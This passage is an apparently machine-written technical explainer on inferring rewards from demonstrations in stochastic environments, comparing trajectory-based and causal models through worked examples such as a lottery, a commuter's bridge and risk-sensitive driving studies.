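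Their solution, ESPER, sorts the recorded trajectories into groups that don't reveal how random events turned out. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average reward. In the lottery, the groups would be "took the payment" and "gambled", with averages of 1 and 0.5, so an operator who asked for 1 would get the safe payment.

With scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0 to the Decision Transformer's −0.02 in the gambling example, 0.99 to 0.80 in Connect Four against a randomised opponent, and 0.81 to 0.57 in the puzzle game 2048. The Decision Transformer's scores are those it got with the most favourable target. Each result averages only three runs, but the gap in the gambling example follows directly from the theory. Paster and co-authors note that the problem had gone unseen on most standard benchmarks because their outcomes are almost deterministic.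 The same was true of the Pittsburgh road network used with the 2008 method.

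## When is the error small, and when is the trajectory model right?

The trajectory model and the causal model agree when every outcome is certain, and they stay close when outcomes are uncertain but little depends on them. To see how close, let V be the value of the next state, m its true average and d = V − m the deviation from that average. For small deviations, exp(d) is roughly 1 + d + d²/2. The average of d is zero and the average of d² is the variance σ², so

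log E[exp(V)] ≈ m + σ²/2

The causal model uses only m, so the trajectory model overvalues an action by about half the variance of what may follow it, plus smaller terms that depend on the skew and on the thickness of the tails. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) uses the same approximation to explain why an agent with this criterion trades average reward against variance, but omits the factor of one half.

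Multiplying all rewards by a factor w multiplies the average by w but the variance by w². Dividing the lottery's rewards by ten makes the safe payment worth 0.1 and the prize 0.5. The gamble's true average is then 0.050, and its value under the trajectory model is 0.063. The trajectory model predicts that the player gambles on 49.1 per cent of plays and the causal model predicts 48.8 per cent, compared with 85 and 38 per cent at the original scale.

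The trajectory model can predict behaviour closely and still give a poor estimate of the rewards. If a Boltzmann-rational player faces the smaller lottery and the prize is the only unknown, Algorithm 1 estimates the prize at 0.41 instead of 0.5, which is much better than its estimate of 2.01 for a prize of 5. Maximising the exact likelihood gives 0.03 for the prize of 0.5, because that method also fits how often the player wins, and the tilt in the odds shrinks only in proportion to the rewards, not to their square. Even in the small lottery, the trajectory model predicts that a player who values the prize at 0.5 will win 15 per cent of her gambles. As the rewards shrink further, the exact likelihood's estimate approaches one nineteenth of the true prize.

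Low stakes also make behaviour uninformative. A player who gambles 48.8 per cent of the time is hard to tell from one who decides by tossing a coin. An analyst would need about 1,600 plays to bring the standard error down to the size of that difference, 1.2 percentage points.

### Why a small variance is not enough

The lottery and the commuter's bridge both have a variance of 2.25, so the approximation gives an error of 1.1 for each. The actual errors are 2.3 for the lottery and 0.9 for the bridge. The approximation is too low for the lottery because the exponential gives extra weight to the rare, large win.

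The free ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 20 has a variance of only 0.0004, yet the trajectory model overvalues it by 6.2. An environment can therefore be almost deterministic and still produce a large error if a rare outcome is good enough.

The range of outcome values is a safer guide to the size of the error. Hoeffding's lemma implies that the error can't exceed D²/8, where D is the difference in value between the best and worst possible next states. This limit is about 0.03 when D is 0.5, and 0.125 when D is 1. An error of 0.125 on one action changes the odds of choosing it by about 13 per cent. The values have to include everything that follows, so D is large when a possible slip loses little reward immediately but ruins the rest of the episode.

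### Noise that affects every action equally

An error changes the predicted choices only if it differs between actions. Suppose that on one day in ten, snow adds 30 minutes to the commuter's trip whichever road she takes, which is a loss of 3 in her units. The causal model subtracts 0.30 from the value of each road, and the trajectory model subtracts 0.10. Because each model subtracts the same amount from every road, the snow doesn't affect either model's prediction of which road she takes.

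In general, if a random amount X adds to the value of every action, with the same distribution whatever the agent does, then

log E[exp(v(a) + X)] = v(a) + log E[exp(X)]

The last term doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels when the model compares actions. Snow falls on a tenth of the commuter's trips, and if her dislike of snow were the only unknown, fitting the exact likelihood would still lead to the wrong conclusion that she doesn't mind it. If she could also take a train that runs normally in snow, the noise would no longer be the same for all her options, and the trajectory model would make driving look too attractive.

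Noise in an agent's position usually does more harm than noise in its total reward. Imagine a robot arm that aims at a target and is penalised by half the square of its distance from the target. Where it lands differs from where it aims by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the causal model, this noise lowers the value of every aim by 0.125 and changes nothing else. In the trajectory model, it reduces the penalty for aiming off-centre by a fifth, so the model predicts less accurate aiming.

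### Long horizons

Small errors can add up. Suppose the commuter can take a motorway with a fixed travel time or a city route with 40 junctions and the same average time. Each junction shortens or lengthens her trip by two minutes, depending on an independent coin toss. The error is 0.02 at one junction but reaches 0.79 over the whole route. The trajectory model therefore predicts that she takes the city route 69 per cent of the time, when she should be indifferent.

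If a single cause, such as the day's traffic, decides all 40 delays, the error is much larger. The city route is then either 80 minutes faster or 80 minutes slower, the error is 7.3, and the model predicts the city route 99.9 per cent of the time. The error depends on the spread of total reward over the rest of the episode, so an analyst who checks each junction separately and treats the delays as independent would miss this.

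### Agents that choose their odds

In some problems the trajectory model has no error, because the agent sets the probabilities of what happens next. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* defines a class of control problems with this property. Without control, the system moves from state x to state x' with probability p(x'|x), called the passive dynamics. The controller may replace these probabilities with any others, π(x'|x), as long as moves that are impossible under p stay impossible. It incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

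If r(x) is the reward in state x and z(x) is the exponential of its value, the best achievable z satisfies

z(x) = exp(r(x)) · Σ p(x'|x) · z(x')

This equation is linear in z, which makes it easy to solve, and it has the same form as Algorithm 1's backward sweep. The best controller multiplies each passive probability by z(x') and rescales. Each trajectory's probability under this controller is proportional to its passive probability times the exponential of its total reward. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) gives the same solution as a normalised product of the free dynamics and the exponentiated costs.

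A boat left to drift passes an island on the left or the right with equal probability, and passing on the right is worth 3 more to the captain. If the penalty for steering is the divergence from those even odds, she steers so that the boat passes on the right 95 per cent of the time. The numbers are the same as for the commuter's bridge, but here the captain's steering produces the 95 per cent. An analyst who treated the boat's course as luck would discard the evidence of what she wants.

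Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, study how to infer rewards from such agents. They point out that only one set of rewards fits the agent's policy, whereas many can fit the same policy in an ordinary decision process. If the lottery player could shift the odds by accepting a penalty, how often she won would show whether she valued winning at 5 and losing at 0, or both at 0.5.

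They also identified the agent behind the 2008 formula for deterministic worlds as a controller of this kind, with passive dynamics that make all next states equally likely. For Equation 4, the matching passive dynamics are those of an agent that picks its actions at random. This requires rewards to depend only on states, every state to offer the same number of actions, and all trajectories to have the same length.

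The key restriction in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) is that noise and control must act in the same subspace. Steering a boat can meet this restriction because wind and rudder can both push the boat sideways, but playing a lottery cannot, because the player has no influence on the draw. The penalty for control also has to fall as the noise grows. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, shifting the average by d carries a penalty of d²/(2σ²), so halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same shift. Few engines work that way, although a designer can partly compensate by rescaling the rewards.

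In their 2010 paper, Dvijotham and Todorov also tested how well a linearly solvable model approximates an ordinary problem. The agent moved around a grid with obstacles, where each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise led to another neighbouring square. They fitted the model to the exact visit frequencies of the optimal policy. The inferred policy's cost was 6 per cent above the optimum on the smallest grid (size 9) and 0.3 per cent above it on the largest (size 40).

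That is a good result for a model that assumes the wrong kind of agent, but the test was easy. The discount factor was 0.5, so a penalty ten steps ahead counted for only about a thousandth of its size, and errors had little chance to build up. A failed move also left the agent close to where it wanted to be, and there was no disastrous state nearby.

Researchers have used the same framework for living agents. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* models an animal as receiving a reward in each state, minus a penalty equal to the divergence from its passive dynamics. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* applies a similar penalty to planning in the brain. The paper starts with deterministic environments such as mazes, where choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state. There the divergence measures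 the effort of departing from a default policy, and there are no random outcomes whose odds the agent could change.

### A taste for risk, with ordinary luck

A demonstrator with a risk-seeking exponential utility makes the choices the trajectory model predicts, but the outcomes still follow the real odds. Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 framework treats a risk-seeking controller as one of two players in a cooperative game, where the other player shifts the odds in the controller's favour. This second player is only a way to calculate how the controller values a gamble, and it doesn't change the odds in the real system.

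Which estimator works depends on this difference. The table shows estimates of how much three players value a lottery prize, when the true value is 5 for each of them. The first player is Boltzmann-rational, the second likes risk, and the third can shift the odds at a cost. Each estimator uses the recorded choices and wins from unlimited plays.

| Player | Gambles | Wins per gamble | Algorithm 1 | Exact likelihood | Causal model |
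|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 37.8% | 10% | 2.01 | 0.35 | 5 |
| Risk-seeking | 85.3% | 10% | 5 | 1.22 | 27.6 |
| Shifts the odds | 85.3% | 94.3% | no finite value | 5 | no finite value |

Each estimator is right for exactly one player. The third player wins on 80 per cent of all plays, but Algorithm 1 and the causal model can't predict a win rate above 10 per cent, however large the prize, because both use the true odds to predict the outcome of a choice. To justify using the exact likelihood, the analyst therefore needs to see the demonstrator both gamble often and win more often than the true odds would allow.

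### Optimistic people

People may also believe their odds are better than they are. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulate this by changing the transition probabilities that a planner uses. Their optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω · value), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. At ω = 1, the resulting probabilities are the tilted dynamics of the trajectory model. Negative values of ω produce a pessimist.

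In the lottery, an optimist with ω = 1 expects to win 94 per cent of the time and values the gamble at 4.71. The trajectory model uses the same odds, however, and then subtracts a divergence of 1.96, which leaves 2.76. If the optimist chose between the two actions with Boltzmann noise, she would gamble on 97.6 per cent of plays. Fitted to those choices, Algorithm 1 would estimate the prize at 7.0 and the causal model would estimate it at 47. Both estimates are wrong, but the trajectory model's error is far smaller because the causal model assumes that she knows the odds.

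Despite its name, the paper's version of the illusion of control is a different distortion. It raises each probability to a power n and rescales, regardless of how good the outcome is. When n is above 1, likely outcomes seem even more likely, so at n = 2 the lottery player believes that she wins only 1.2 per cent of the time, which makes her less willing to gamble. Of the two biases, optimism matches the trajectory model more closely.

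Chan and his co-authors then measured how much an observer could learn from each kind of simulated person. They generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to two states. The observer knew the person's bias and had to find the true reward among 64 candidates. With 30 recorded steps from each starting state, optimists with ω = 3.16 were the most informative. People with n = 0.1, who treat rare outcomes as nearly as likely as common ones, were second, and ordinary Boltzmann-rational people were third. All three revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational person.

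For example, in a grid with a hole, a rational person moves away from the hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so we can't learn from her move which one she prefers. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the reward she prefers.

The benefit depends on knowing about the bias. When the observer assumed Boltzmann-rational choice and the person had some other bias, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough, even without its exact strength. This gives some support to choosing the trajectory model for people known to be optimistic, but the experiments did not include that model, and all the people in them were simulated. There is also no reason to expect real optimism to have ω fixed at 1.

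### Knowing the outcome in advance

If the commuter has an app that reports each morning whether the bridge is open, the outcome-sample model (Equation 3) describes her well, and she saves the average of 7.5 minutes a day that it predicts. An analyst who doesn't know about the app and tries to match that average with the causal model will find that no weight on time fits, because nobody without a forecast can save more than five minutes a day on average. Fitting with the exact likelihood of Equation 4 does give a weight, but it is 0.38 instead of 1.

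A better remedy is to make the app's report part of the state. If the agent sees the full list of outcomes before it starts, this makes the causal model identical to Equation 3. The causal model can also handle an imperfect forecast, which Equation 3 can't. If the app is right four times in five, the causal model predicts that the agent takes the bridge on 80 per cent of mornings when the app reports it open and on 40 per cent of the others.

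### Demonstrators who avoid risk

Neither model suits a demonstrator who dislikes risk. If the lottery player has the opposite exponential attitude to risk, she values the gamble at −log E[exp(−X)], or 0.10, and gambles on 29 per cent of plays. The prize is worth 5 to her, but the causal model estimates it at 1.05, Algorithm 1 at 0.74 and the exact likelihood at 0.08. The trajectory model is further from the truth because it corrects for a liking for risk when she in fact dislikes it.

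Reversing the sign in the trajectory model would fix this example, but exponential utility has a known flaw. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) cite the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that slight caution about moderate stakes implies absurd caution about large ones. Someone with an exponential utility function who is indifferent to a coin toss that wins 110 or loses 100 would refuse any coin toss that could lose 800, however large the prize.

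They instead estimate the demonstrator's attitude to risk from the data. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, an earlier version of the work by Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, assumes that the demonstrator has a set of probability distributions in mind and judges each action by the highest average cost that any of them gives. She is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst case if it contains every possible distribution. The trajectory model's agent also replaces the true probabilities, but it chooses the replacement most favourable to itself.

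An observer can't separate a player's attitude to risk from her rewards by watching a single gamble. A cautious player who assumes a 5 per cent chance of winning 5 behaves just like a player who knows that the chance is 10 per cent and values the prize at 2.5. Majumdar and colleagues address this by treating behaviour before and after a random event separately. After the event, the demonstrator knows the outcome, so ordinary methods can estimate her rewards. Given those estimates, her preparations before the event reveal her attitude to risk.

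One study tested a risk-sensitive model on ten people in a driving game. Each person followed a car that chose a random manoeuvre every two seconds, and had to stay close without passing it. The players knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Some dropped back before each manoeuvre, and others stayed close throughout. With one minute of training data per person, the risk-sensitive model predicted their distance from the car better than a risk-neutral model did for eight of the ten, by as much as 30 per cent.

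Averaged over all ten people, the risk-sensitive model's error was only slightly lower than the risk-neutral model's (5.85 against 5.96), because its error for one person was about twice as large (11.6 against 5.6). For that person, the method had ruled out almost no distributions, which suggests that there was too little data. The method also never restores a distribution it has ruled out, so its results can be wrong when a driver changes style halfway through.

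Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a realistic simulator, a steering wheel and pedals, and a maximum likelihood fit. The prediction of following distance improved for all ten people, by 2.6 to 22 per cent, with an average of about 11 per cent. The largest gain was for a driver who kept about six car lengths back. The lead car braked with probability 0.3, but the set of probabilities inferred for this driver put braking between roughly 0.5 and 0.85. Three of the driver's four main cost weights hardly differed between the two models, so the gain came mostly from the assumed probabilities.

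The comparison model averages costs over outcomes before applying Boltzmann choice, so it resembles the causal model, and the experiment does not directly test the trajectory model. Also, nobody told the drivers the odds, so the inferred sets may reflect mistaken beliefs as much as a dislike of risk.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead models the demonstrator as a learner whose value function follows prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge gains and losses differently. It fits the function's parameters by gradient steps, but the analyst has to choose the function's form beforehand.

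Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a distribution of rewards for each state and action, where most methods estimate a single number. They compare the demonstrator's full distribution of total rewards with the learned policy's, not just the averages. The analyst has to supply the attitude to risk, for example by scoring each policy by the average of its worst outcomes, because the method doesn't infer it.

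In a small grid, the demonstrator could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward varied from visit to visit. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten episodes. The method recovered both goals and the extra variance of the second. A Bayesian method that matched only averages did not recover the variance.

They also trained risk-averse experts on simulated robots that sometimes suffered a large random penalty, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 70 points at each step above a set speed. From ten demonstrations, the method scored 3,469 on the running robot HalfCheetah, close to the expert's 3,540. Copying the expert's actions scored 2,828, and a maximum entropy method that assumes a risk-neutral expert scored 1,259. On a hopping robot, the method scored 886, copying scored 346 and the maximum entropy method scored 260, compared with the expert's 892. In these tests, the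 rewards were random instead of the transitions.
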